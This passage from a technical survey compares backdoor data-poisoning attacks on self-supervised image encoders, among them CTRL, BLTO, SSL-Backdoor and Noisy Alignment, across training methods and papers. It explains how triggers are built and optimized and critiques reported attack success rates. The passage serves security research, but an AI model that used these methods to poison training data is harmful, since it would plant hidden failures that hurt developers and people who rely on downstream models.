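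Yue and colleagues showed the effect of frequency with supervised classifiers. They trained each classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and then filtered the test images.

| Trigger frequencies | ASR before filtering | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| High: (28, 0), (30, 0), (31, 0) | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Medium: (1, 10), (1, 9), (0, 10) | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Low: (1, 7), (3, 6), (5, 3) | 88.2% | 84.7% |

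The high-frequency trigger worked best until the filter removed it. This suggests the same weakness that later tests found in CTRL, although the experiment doesn't show what happens when a self-supervised encoder trains on blurred views.

In the self-supervised experiments, Yue and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and built classifiers for three datasets. The attack success rate was 92.1% for SimCLR and 91.6% for MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 itself, and at least 99.7% for both on STL-10. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it was 95.6% and 94.6%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case.

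GTSRB has no automobile category, so Yue and colleagues chose the target after the attack, using whichever category the triggered images fell into. This was the 30 speed limit for SimCLR and the 100 speed limit for MoCo v2. The GTSRB figures therefore don't measure a targeted attack. On STL-10, which includes cars, the trigger did lead to the intended category.

Yue and colleagues say they used each training method's default augmentations, and they describe blur as one of MoCo v2's improvements. But they don't compare training with and without blur, so its effect on the attack remains an open question. Their account of the experiments also doesn't include a poison rate, which makes it hard to compare the attack with CTRL at 1%.

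Their trigger is considerably stronger too. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.1 decibels, which corresponds to a change of about 16 levels per color value, roughly five times the change in a CTRL poison. In a version of the paper published in 2023, Yue, Lv and colleagues (*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*) increase the trigger's strength until a standard measure of structural similarity between clean and poisoned images falls to just above 0.9, where 1 means identical.

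### Does this attack control training?

Sun and colleagues list the attack by Yue and colleagues with BadEncoder, as one that tampers with the encoder during training. This appears to be a mistake, because both versions of Yue and colleagues' paper describe an attacker who alters part of a dataset and has no control over training, and the self-supervised experiments use ordinary SimCLR and MoCo v2. The attack is pure data poisoning, like CTRL.

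Several newer attacks with hidden triggers require the attacker to control the encoder's training. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) retrains an encoder with an extra loss that makes it respond to the chosen trigger but not to other small disturbances. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker trains the encoder and optimizes a hidden trigger that changes from image to image.

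*FreqDoor* (2026) applies frequency triggers to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It changes a narrow band of frequencies, pairs the altered images with an answer the attacker wants, and fine-tunes the model on them. A second loss preserves the model's normal behavior on clean inputs. An attacker who can only post images on the web can't add such losses or choose the answers, so the success of these attacks is weak evidence of what a faint trigger can do through poisoning alone.

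## Triggers optimized against a simulated learner

CTRL's trigger works only if the developer's augmentations leave it intact, so the attacker has to guess which ones the developer will use. BLTO, the 2024 attack by Sun and colleagues, reduces the guesswork by simulating the developer's training and adjusting the trigger until it works. Its success rates are among the highest for any poisoning attack, but the poisons account for only part of that success.

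### Why triggers made for supervised learning do poorly

Supervised classifiers are vulnerable to many faint triggers. WaNet warps the image slightly, ISSBA adds a hidden pattern that differs for each image, and other attacks apply an Instagram-style photo filter. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* tested these triggers on self-supervised encoders. Across six combinations of pretraining and final dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 10.9% for WaNet, 25.9% for one filter (with results from 1% to 73%), and 21.5% for another. ISSBA averaged 11.0% on an encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

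These tests used BadEncoder's procedure, which gives the attacker control of training. Most of the triggers failed even with that control, so they would probably do no better if the attacker could only poison the data.

Sun and colleagues report poisoning results for one supervised trigger, Narcissus, which adds the same perturbation to every image. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 73.0% for SimCLR and 58.6% for BYOL, but 3.5% for SimSiam, which is below chance. Narcissus was allowed pixel changes four times as large as BLTO's.

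### A trigger the encoder has learned to ignore

The paper that tested WaNet and the filters explains their failure with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of augmentations used in training. An encoder $f$ is "perfectly trained" if

$$f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \in \mathcal{A}$$

Suppose the trigger $T$ is one of these augmentations. Substituting $T$ for $A_2$ gives $f(T(x)) = f(A_1(x))$, so a dog with the trigger has the same features as any other view of that dog. A classifier built on those features must give both the same label, so the trigger can't change the label. For example, an attacker can't use grayscale conversion as a trigger if the encoder has learned to ignore it completely.

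The theorem nearly restates its definition, which no useful encoder meets exactly. It also doesn't directly cover WaNet's warp, which isn't one of the usual augmentations. The paper addresses this gap with the empirical claim that trained encoders are also insensitive to many small changes that resemble their augmentations. In its test, a SimCLR encoder's features for WaNet images overlapped with those for augmented images, and a classifier separated the two poorly. This result suggests the claim is right, but the test covers only one trigger.

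An experiment by Saha and colleagues is better evidence for the general idea. They put the patch in only one of the two views, which effectively made it an augmentation and removed most of the attack's effect.

A trigger outside the augmentation set can still fail, as CTRL's does when blur erases it.

### INACTIVE controls the encoder's training

The same paper introduces INACTIVE, an attack that trains a small network to add a trigger to images. One loss makes the colors of triggered images differ from those of augmented images. Another moves the features of triggered images toward those of reference images, and a third keeps the change hard to see. In one test, removing the color loss lowered ASR from 99.6% to 67.8%, so the color difference seems to make the attack more effective.

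INACTIVE achieves an average attack success rate of 99.1%, but its attacker starts with a clean encoder, knows which augmentations the developer used, and updates the encoder's weights along with the trigger, so this is not a poisoning result.

### BLTO's two loops

BLTO creates its trigger with a generator $g_\psi$, a convolutional network with weights $\psi$ that takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy. The added pattern depends on the image, and no color value may change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a limit usually written as 8/255.

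The attacker's goal is a two-level optimization problem:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[S\big(f_{\theta}(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_{\theta}(t_2(x_r))\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D \,\cup\, g_\psi(x_r)}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(x;\theta')$$

Here $S$ measures similarity, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations, $D$ is a set of clean images, $x_r$ stands for the reference images, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the ordinary self-supervised loss. If the target category is trucks, the first line rewards a trigger that makes any image, such as a dog, look like a truck to the encoder. The second line requires the encoder to be trained on the clean images plus trucks with the trigger.

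An exact solution would require training a new encoder for every candidate trigger. BLTO uses a cheaper procedure:

1. The generator adds its current trigger to the reference images, which join the clean images.
2. In the inner loop, a surrogate encoder trains on this poisoned set for a number of steps. By default it uses SimSiam.
3. In the outer loop, the surrogate's weights stay fixed while the generator changes. Each step moves the features of triggered images closer to those of the reference images.
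4. The procedure repeats, and from time to time the surrogate restarts from fresh weights. Sun and colleagues added the restarts to escape poor local solutions.

The attacker then inserts reference images with the finished trigger into the developer's data. As in SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, every poisoned image shows the target category. At test time, the attacker has to run the generator on each image, so a printed sticker wouldn't work.

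The surrogate's augmentations include Gaussian blur, which may be why BLTO survived blur on ImageNet-100 when CTRL did not.

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the distribution of the developer's data, but in their main experiments they trained the generator on the developer's own images. For CIFAR-10, they used 500 truck images as reference images and the other 49,500 training images as the clean set. A real attacker would usually have to train the generator on substitute images.

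### Original results

The table gives BLTO's ASR at a poison rate of 1%, with SimSiam as the surrogate. The target categories were truck, apple and nautilus.

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

On the last two datasets, that rate covers essentially the whole target category.

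Both loops contribute to the attack. Without the inner loop, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% for SimCLR, 60.1% for BYOL and 17.4% for SimSiam. Without the outer loop, the generator never learned a useful trigger, and the success rate was about 12% for all three methods.

The surrogate doesn't need to match the developer's training method. Triggers optimized with SimCLR as the surrogate had an attack success rate of 91.5% against SimCLR, 78.6% against BYOL and 87.6% against SimSiam. BYOL was the weakest surrogate, with rates of 72.0%, 76.4% and 74.1% against the same three methods. Even against BYOL, its triggers did worse than those optimized with SimSiam.

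BLTO also transfers well between architectures. Against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was between 86.8% and 93.4% for eight convolutional encoders, although the surrogate was always a ResNet-18. On ImageNet-100, the rate was 96.5% for a ResNet-34 and 82.7% for a vision transformer.

In another experiment, the developer pretrained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while the attacker poisoned only CIFAR-10 images. ASR was 96.9% when CIFAR-10 made up half of the data, 95.7% at a quarter and 99.4% at 1%. The result at 1% is less surprising given that poisons were always 1% of the whole set. Every CIFAR-10 image in that mixture must therefore have been a poison, which left no clean CIFAR-10 trucks to counteract them.

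BLTO also reached 87.6% to 96.2% when the final classifier used STL-10. Both datasets include trucks, the target category, although Sun and colleagues describe them as having no overlap. The result therefore doesn't show whether the attack works on a task without that category.

### Why the trigger resembles the target category

Subtracting an original image from its triggered copy shows what the generator added. For the nautilus target, Sun and colleagues found tentacle-like patterns spread across the image. They argue that these patterns are hard to crop or blur away and strengthen the link between triggered images and the target category. Because the patterns vary, uniformity may also push the poisons apart less.

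The optimization itself suggests another reason. A trigger can affect the similarity $S$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dS}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial \psi} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\psi}$$

The first term is the trigger's direct effect on an image's features while the encoder stays fixed. The second is its indirect effect, through what the encoder learns from the poisons. BLTO's outer loop uses only the gradient from the first term. The poisons still influence the surrogate in the next inner loop, but the generator receives no gradient through that influence.

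The outer loop is therefore the usual way to build a targeted adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes an already trained model mistake one category for another. Sun and colleagues refer readers to TTP, an earlier project on such perturbations, for the generator's code.

The restarts probably reinforce this tendency. A generator and a surrogate that train together for a long time could converge on an arbitrary pattern that only that surrogate associates with trucks. A fresh surrogate hasn't learned this association, so restarting favors features that any encoder associates with trucks. Those features should also work on the developer's encoder, even if it wasn't trained on any poisoned images.

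### The trigger works on clean encoders

Chen and colleagues tested this while comparing BLTO with Noisy Alignment. They found that BLTO's trigger gave an ASR of 80% to 90% on encoders without any backdoor training. They then adjusted BLTO's results for the ASR of clean encoders, but they don't define the adjustment. The clean-encoder figures below rest on the assumption that it was simple subtraction, which reproduces the 80% to 90% range on CIFAR-10.

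| Training method | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet-100, poisoned | ImageNet-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 45.1% | 11.1% |
| BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 77.6% | 30.5% |
| SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 31.6% | 8.5% |
| SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 51.0% | 17.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on more than 80% of images even with clean encoders, and poisoning raised the success rate by only 9 to 18 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, the trigger was much less effective on clean encoders, though still well above the 1% expected by chance, and poisoning added 23 to 47 points.

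This changes what the ASR means for a developer. Removing all the poisons before training prevents a planted backdoor, but it doesn't help against an adversarial perturbation, which exploits a weakness already in the clean encoder. The colored squares used in SSL-Backdoor clearly act as backdoor triggers, since they almost never cause misclassification into the target category when the encoder is clean.

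### The BLTO paper's clean baseline

Sun and colleagues' main results seem to contradict this finding. They report an ASR of about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, whereas Chen and colleagues' figures imply more than 80%.

Sun and colleagues most likely measured this baseline without a trigger. They use one set of baseline figures for SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO, although the three attacks have different triggers. The baseline is close to chance on all three datasets, as it would be for an accurate classifier tested on unaltered images. If there was no trigger, the two papers' results agree, and the 10% figure doesn't measure how BLTO's trigger affects a clean encoder.

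If Sun and colleagues did apply BLTO's trigger, the results conflict, which would have to be due to differences in setup. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' encoders were 70% to 83% accurate, compared with 90% or more in the original experiments, and their version of BLTO had a higher attack success rate.

The BLTO paper seems to have swapped figures in another table with those of its temperature experiment. As printed, the table can mislead in the opposite direction, because it gives an ASR of 90.9% for an unpoisoned MoCo encoder, which looks like direct confirmation of Chen and colleagues' result. Swapping the figures back gives 10.2% for the unpoisoned encoder, 12.2% for SSL-Backdoor, 26.8% for CTRL and 81.9% for BLTO, which fits the paper's other results much better.

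### Other evidence from the same attack

One of Sun and colleagues' defense tests comes close to testing the trigger on a clean encoder. They used distillation, training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on only clean CIFAR-10 images. This lowered BLTO's ASR only from 90.3% to 81.1%, although distillation had worked well against SSL-Backdoor. The new encoder could have inherited some of the backdoor from the poisoned one, but 81% is also about what a clean encoder would give in Chen and colleagues' tests.

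The effect of the poison rate also suggests that the trigger may hardly need poisons. Sun and colleagues plot BYOL's ASR on CIFAR-10 for rates up to 1.2%, on a scale that starts at 60%, so even the lowest rates they plotted seem to have given an ASR far above chance. A very efficient backdoor could also explain this.

Dai and colleagues provide a partial control by measuring how much a trigger increases the average cosine similarity between the features of images from different categories. In encoders poisoned with BLTO on ImageNet-100, BLTO's trigger raised it by 0.11 to 0.24. In encoders trained on CIFAR-10 without poisons, the same trigger raised it by 0.03 to 0.12, while Noisy Alignment's patch raised it by at most 0.012. BLTO's trigger therefore makes features from different categories more similar even in encoders that weren't trained on it. However, this doesn't show that the features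 end up near the target category, and the clean encoders were trained on a different dataset from the poisoned ones.

### Separating the planted effect

The basic control is to train two encoders on data that differ only in the poisons and to test both with the same trigger. The clean encoder's training data should include the same photographs without the trigger, because leaving them out would also remove pictures of the target category. Poisoning adds $P - C$ percentage points to the ASR, where $P$ is the poisoned encoder's ASR and $C$ is the clean encoder's.

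This difference can be misleading when $C$ is high. If a trigger already succeeds on 86% of images with a clean encoder, poisoning can't add more than 14 points. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining images that poisoning captures:

$$\frac{P-C}{1-C}$$

For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, this is $13.1/14.0$, or about 94%, and for the other three methods it is between 92% and 95%. On ImageNet-100 it ranges from 25% for SimSiam to 68% for BYOL. The poisons may therefore have created a strong backdoor on CIFAR-10 that the raw difference doesn't show. But the measure is unstable when so few images remain, and it assumes that the poisoned encoder misclassifies every image that the clean encoder misclassified.

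A better test would weaken the trigger until it barely affects the clean encoder. For example, if a trigger limited to 2/255 succeeded 12% of the time on a clean encoder and 70% on a poisoned one, most of the effect would have to come from poisoning. The test would also need several training runs, since the results of some attacks vary greatly between runs.

Narcissus needs the same control. Sun and colleagues group it with supervised attacks that combine a trigger with content from the target category, so its 73.0% result for SimCLR may also include an adversarial effect.

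### How well the trigger is hidden

Some BLTO triggers are visible despite the method's pixel limit. Dai and colleagues measured the structural similarity between poisoned and original images. BLTO and CTRL scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 (0.953 and 0.954), but on ImageNet-100 BLTO scored 0.825 and CTRL 0.993. Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimization works poorly on complex images.

The INACTIVE paper doesn't count BLTO as invisible. It reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.7 decibels for BLTO on CIFAR-10. Limiting the change in each pixel to 8/255 guarantees at least 30.1, so that test may have used a slightly stronger trigger than the original. Either way, the ratio is so close to the minimum that the generator must have changed most pixels by nearly the full amount allowed.

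### Other optimized triggers

Dai and colleagues' 2026 comparison covers six attacks, all of which only poison data. Of these, only BLTO optimizes the trigger itself. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment optimize where the trigger goes but keep its pattern fixed. INACTIVE and DSBA also optimize their triggers, but both need control of the encoder's training.

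## Contrastive, non-contrastive and self-distillation methods compared

If some training methods resisted poisoning, choosing one of them would be an easy defense. Testing this requires keeping the attack fixed and changing only the method, but most attack papers differ in trigger size, image size and training recipe. The best comparison so far, by Dai and colleagues (2026), ran six attacks against SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam in a single setup.

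### Four methods in one setup

On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, chose "truck" as the target category and trained ResNet-18 encoders for 600 epochs. The training method affected the CTRL attack most. CTRL's attack success rate was 97.9% with SimCLR, 93.2% with SimSiam and about 66% with BYOL, but only about 10% with MoCo v2, which is chance level. SSL-Backdoor's success rate ranged from about 13% with MoCo v2 to 39% with BYOL.

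The training method made little difference to the two strongest attacks. BLTO's success rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.8%, although its trigger also works on some clean encoders. Noisy Alignment's success rate exceeded 88% with every method and was close to 100% with SimCLR and BYOL.

On ImageNet-100, the attack success rates (ASR) of SSL-Backdoor and CTRL stayed near chance with all four methods. BLTO's ASR was about ten points lower than on CIFAR-10 and fluctuated a lot during training. Noisy Alignment's ASR was again close to 100%, except with MoCo v2, where it reached about 85%. These encoders were weak, with clean accuracy between 32% (MoCo v2) and 51% (BYOL).

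A low ASR can mean that the encoder never learned the trigger, or that it learned the trigger but placed triggered images near the wrong category. The same paper reports how much each trigger raises the average cosine similarity between different categories, which helps distinguish these cases.

| Attack and dataset | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
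| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

MoCo v2 has the smallest increase in every row. Its features hardly changed with CTRL, so the encoder seems not to have learned the trigger at all. But a small increase doesn't guarantee safety, since Noisy Alignment succeeded on most CIFAR-10 images with an increase of only 0.14.

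### Two attacks that stayed at chance

Dai and colleagues left PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder out of the ImageNet-100 tests because both scored about 10% on CIFAR-10 with every method. They argue that both attacks need a target category absent from the pretraining data. CIFAR-10 has thousands of clean truck images, and they think these interfere with the link between the trigger and the truck category.

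Earlier results make this hard to accept. In the original tests, the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder both exceeded 96% with the target category in the pretraining set. Noisy Alignment also worked in the new tests, with the same clean truck images in the set.

PoisonedEncoder may fail because its basic form targets only particular photographs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the CTRL paper, also measured chance-level results for it (10.7% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10) and attributed them to this design. CorruptEncoder's failure is harder to explain. It uses much the same layout as Noisy Alignment but was designed for only a few reference images, which may not be enough on CIFAR-10.

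### The same attacks in different papers

The table compares these results with those of other papers. Chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. A range means the paper's text gives only the limits, and a dash means there is no comparable test.

| Attack | Source | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| SSL-Backdoor | Dai and colleagues | 13–39% | 13% | 39% | 13–39% |
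| SSL-Backdoor | Chen and colleagues | 69.2% | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor | Sun and colleagues | 20.8% | – | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| SSL-Backdoor | CTRL paper | 33.2% | – | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CTRL | Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | 10% | 66% | 93.2% |
| CTRL, no blur | Chen and colleagues | 81.1% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| CTRL, no blur | Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | – | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| CTRL, no blur | CTRL paper | 85.3% | – | 61.9% | 74.9% |
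| BLTO | Dai and colleagues | 90.8% | 91–93% | 92.8% | 91–93% |
| BLTO | Chen and colleagues | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| BLTO | Sun and colleagues | 91.3% | – | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | Dai and colleagues | near 100% | over 88% | near 100% | over 88% |
| Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues | 85.6% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| **ImageNet-100** | | | | | |
| SSL-Backdoor | Dai and colleagues | chance | chance | chance | chance |
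| SSL-Backdoor | Saha and colleagues | – | 9% | 29% | – |
| SSL-Backdoor | Chen and colleagues | 33.9% | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% |
| SSL-Backdoor | Sun and colleagues | 6.2% | – | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor | CTRL paper | 10.2% | – | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| CTRL | Dai and colleagues | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| CTRL, with blur | Chen and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| CTRL, no blur | Sun and colleagues | 46.6% | – | 43.2% | 35.6% |
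| CTRL, no blur | CTRL paper | 20.4% | – | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| BLTO | Dai and colleagues | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| BLTO | Chen and colleagues | 51.0% | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% |
| BLTO | Sun and colleagues | 96.5% | – | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | Dai and colleagues | near 100% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues | 64.8% | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |

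Reported attack success rates often vary more between papers than between training methods. For SSL-Backdoor against BYOL on ImageNet-100, they range from chance to 70% across papers, while the largest gap between methods within any one of these papers is 36 percentage points.

### Why SSL-Backdoor ranges from chance to 70%

Neither poison rate nor blur can explain the high results on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the images and blurred half of the views, but measured the highest attack success rates. The three papers with lower success rates for SimCLR and SimSiam all used a 1% poison rate, and two of them used no blur. On CIFAR-10, the poison rate probably does matter, because Chen and colleagues used five times as many poisoned images as the others.

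Trigger size probably explains the chance-level results. Dai and colleagues used a patch of the same pixel size on both datasets, and they attribute the failure on ImageNet-100 to how little of a 224-pixel image it covers. Their similarity scores support this explanation. The poisoned ImageNet-100 images had a structural similarity of 0.991 to the originals, which suggests a patch far smaller than the usual 50-pixel square, which replaces 5% of the image.

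The patch's small size may also have weakened the attack in the CTRL paper, where a 5×5-pixel patch covers 0.6% of a 64×64-pixel image. But size can't be the only factor, because the same patch covers 2.4% of the image on both CIFAR datasets, and the ASR was 33% to 53% on CIFAR-10 compared with only 4% to 6% on CIFAR-100.

**Target category.** Saha and colleagues tested BYOL with ten pairs of category and trigger, and the results varied enough to cover most of the disagreement. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* by keeping the trigger fixed. They put the same patch on two ImageNet-100 categories and trained SimCLR on each poisoned set. The ASR was 53.5% for one category and 75.0% for the other, but with one run each, chance could account for part of the gap.

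**Training length and the final classifier.** Chen and colleagues took their trigger squares and most of their settings from Saha and colleagues, but reported much higher attack success rates: 51% rather than 9% for MoCo v2, and 70% rather than 29% for BYOL. They trained for 300 epochs instead of 200 and scaled the encoder's features to a common length before training the classifier. They may also have used more labels, and using more labels strengthened the attack in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

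Like Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with a patch on one category, and they measured almost the same ASRs, 50.4% for MoCo v2 and 72.4% for BYOL. They used only a tenth of the labels and describe no scaling of features, so a high ASR seems to require neither the full set of labels nor feature scaling. Longer training or an easier target category could explain the high ASRs in both papers. Their results for SimCLR differ widely, however, at 74.5% and 33.9%.

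Longer training doesn't always help an attacker, since the attack success rates of CTRL and CorruptEncoder can fall late in training. Chen and colleagues report results from the end of training rather than the best checkpoint, so checkpoint selection didn't inflate their figures. Nobody seems to have varied the training length for SSL-Backdoor alone.

None of these causes clearly explains the 6% to 14% that Sun and colleagues measured. Their encoders were accurate, they used the official attack code, and they poisoned the whole target category (nautilus). But they classified each image by its nearest labeled neighbors instead of with a linear probe. This might lower the ASR, though they don't compare the two methods.

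### Why CTRL fails in some setups

Dai and colleagues suggest that CTRL fails with MoCo v2 because MoCo v2's slowly updated second encoder makes it less sensitive to a fixed frequency pattern. But CTRL reached 66% with BYOL, which also has such an encoder. Gaussian blur is a more likely cause, because the standard MoCo v2 recipe includes it. Blur may not be the only cause, since MoCo v2 had the lowest ASR of the four methods in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests even without blur.

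On ImageNet-100, the trigger may simply have been too faint, because CTRL's fixed change is spread over more pixels. For an image of $N \times N$ pixels, adding 50 to one coefficient changes a color channel by at most

$$\frac{2 \times 50}{N}$$

brightness levels. That is about 3 levels at 32 pixels but only 0.45 at 224 pixels, so rounding to whole levels could erase much of the trigger. Dai and colleagues give a similar explanation in words.

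The calculation assumes that the attacker transforms the whole image at once and doesn't strengthen the trigger to compensate. Sun and colleagues reached 36% to 47% on the same dataset, so their version presumably left a stronger pattern. The calculation also suggests another possible reason why Chen and colleagues, who trained with blur, got near-zero results on ImageNet-100.

### Patterns that hold across papers

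BYOL is more vulnerable than MoCo v2 to poisoning that adds patches to images of a single ImageNet-100 category. Saha et al. found this for all ten of their pairs, and Tejankar et al., Chen et al. and Wang et al. also found BYOL more vulnerable. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because BYOL was more accurate than MoCo v2 in Chen et al.'s tests but less accurate in Wang et al.'s.

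The pattern doesn't extend to other attacks or datasets. With SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured 67.6% for MoCo v2 and 40.1% for BYOL. On ImageNet-100, they also found MoCo v2 more vulnerable than BYOL to both composite attacks, by 13 points for Noisy Alignment and 35 points for CorruptEncoder+. Dai and colleagues, however, found BYOL more vulnerable to Noisy Alignment.

In all four papers that tested CTRL on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was higher with SimCLR than with BYOL. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the method with the higher rate varies by paper.

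Whether a method uses negatives explains very little of the difference in results between methods. SimCLR and MoCo v2 both push the embeddings of different images apart, but they gave the highest and lowest results for CTRL in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. In the ImageNet-100 tests by Wang and colleagues, SimCLR (74.5%) and BYOL (72.4%) were almost equal, and MoCo v2 was more than 20 points lower.

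SSL-Backdoor lowered SimSiam's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 43.3% to 39.1%. Dai and colleagues suggest that SimSiam is more sensitive to strong local changes because it uses neither negatives nor a second encoder. This explanation fits poorly with their view that the patch was too small to learn. Chance variation between training runs could explain the drop.

Avoiding self-supervised learning isn't a reliable defense either. Chen and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on the SSL-Backdoor poisons. On ImageNet-100, the attack success rate against these classifiers was 24.8%, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods, but on CIFAR-10 it was 80.9%, higher than for all four.

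### Barlow Twins and DINO

Almost all the evidence on other training objectives comes from Wang and colleagues. The attacker they study has a copy of an unlabeled dataset and wants to alter some of the images before passing it on, but doesn't know which images belong together. To find a suitable group, the attacker runs every image through an ordinary pretrained encoder and uses one of two selection methods.

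*Clustering* sorts the features into groups with the k-means algorithm and selects the images to poison from the smallest group that has enough of them. Smaller groups tend to contain fewer categories. The results vary between runs, and on CIFAR-10 the most common category made up only about 20% of the poison set in some runs.

*Contrastive selection* looks for a tight group that stands apart from everything else. To choose $M$ poisons, it gives each image $x$ the score

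$$\ell(x)=\sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

where $P_x$ contains the $M$ images most similar to $x$, and $N_x$ contains the next $M$. The attacker poisons the neighbors of the image with the highest score. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the chosen images came from one category, compared with 94.3% for clustering, so the result is close to SSL-Backdoor without the need for labels.

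Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.6% of their ImageNet-100 pretraining images, or roughly 700. Besides the usual methods, they tested three newer ones: Barlow Twins, MoCo v3 and DINO. Barlow Twins uses no negatives and makes each feature agree across two views while keeping different features uncorrelated. MoCo v3 is a later contrastive method often used with vision transformers.

| Training method | ASR, clustering | ASR, contrastive selection |
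|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| MoCo v3 | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| BYOL | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| DINO | 21.4% | 55.0% |

DINO falls between the two versions of MoCo in both columns, so self-distillation gives no obvious protection against this attack. Barlow Twins is about as vulnerable as SimCLR under contrastive selection, which is more evidence that vulnerability doesn't depend mainly on whether a method uses negatives.

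These rates are not quite comparable with those for other attacks, because the attacker has no target category in advance and Wang and colleagues count whichever category receives the most triggered images. This way of counting can only raise the ASR, though probably not by much when nearly all the poisons show one category. Patching random images instead gave an ASR of about 1% with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and Barlow Twins, and 6.5% with BYOL.

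DINO's cropping might weaken patch triggers somewhat. The teacher's large crops would always contain a 50-pixel patch at the center of a 224-pixel image, but a small student crop 96 pixels wide would contain the whole patch only about 13% of the time. With two large crops and six small ones, 12 of the 14 pairs the loss compares include a small crop. Many pairs would therefore have the full trigger only on the teacher's side, and Saha and colleagues found that SSL-Backdoor's effect nearly disappears when only one view carries the trigger. This is a guess about one result, and removing DINO's small crops could test it.

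No one seems to have published a poisoning test of DINOv2, although Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cite that model as a reason to worry about poisoned image collections. SwAV, which matches the cluster assignments of two views, and VICReg, a relative of Barlow Twins, also appear to be untested. It is less certain whether anyone has tested iBOT, DINOv3 or joint-embedding predictive models, which predict the features of hidden image regions. The DINO result may not carry over to iBOT and DINOv2, because both add a masked-image objective.

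### Contrastive clustering

Contrastive clustering trains an encoder and groups the images into clusters at the same time. One part of the loss matches two views of an image, as in SimCLR, and another puts both views in the same cluster. The model outputs a cluster assignment, so nobody needs to train a classifier afterward.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* attacks deep contrastive clustering models by pasting colored squares on training images, without changing the loss, the network or the training settings. The threat model also rules out access to labels, but the experiments used category labels to decide which images got which square. The poison rates of 5% to 20% are far higher than in most encoder attacks.

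In the main experiments, each category had its own square, and test images had a square from a different category. The table gives clustering accuracy for poisoned models.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5% | 88.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-10 | 20% | 90.2% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 5% | 40.5% | 16.7% |
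| ImageNet-Dogs | 10% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 5% | 78.7% | 9.3% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 76.5% | 10.4% |

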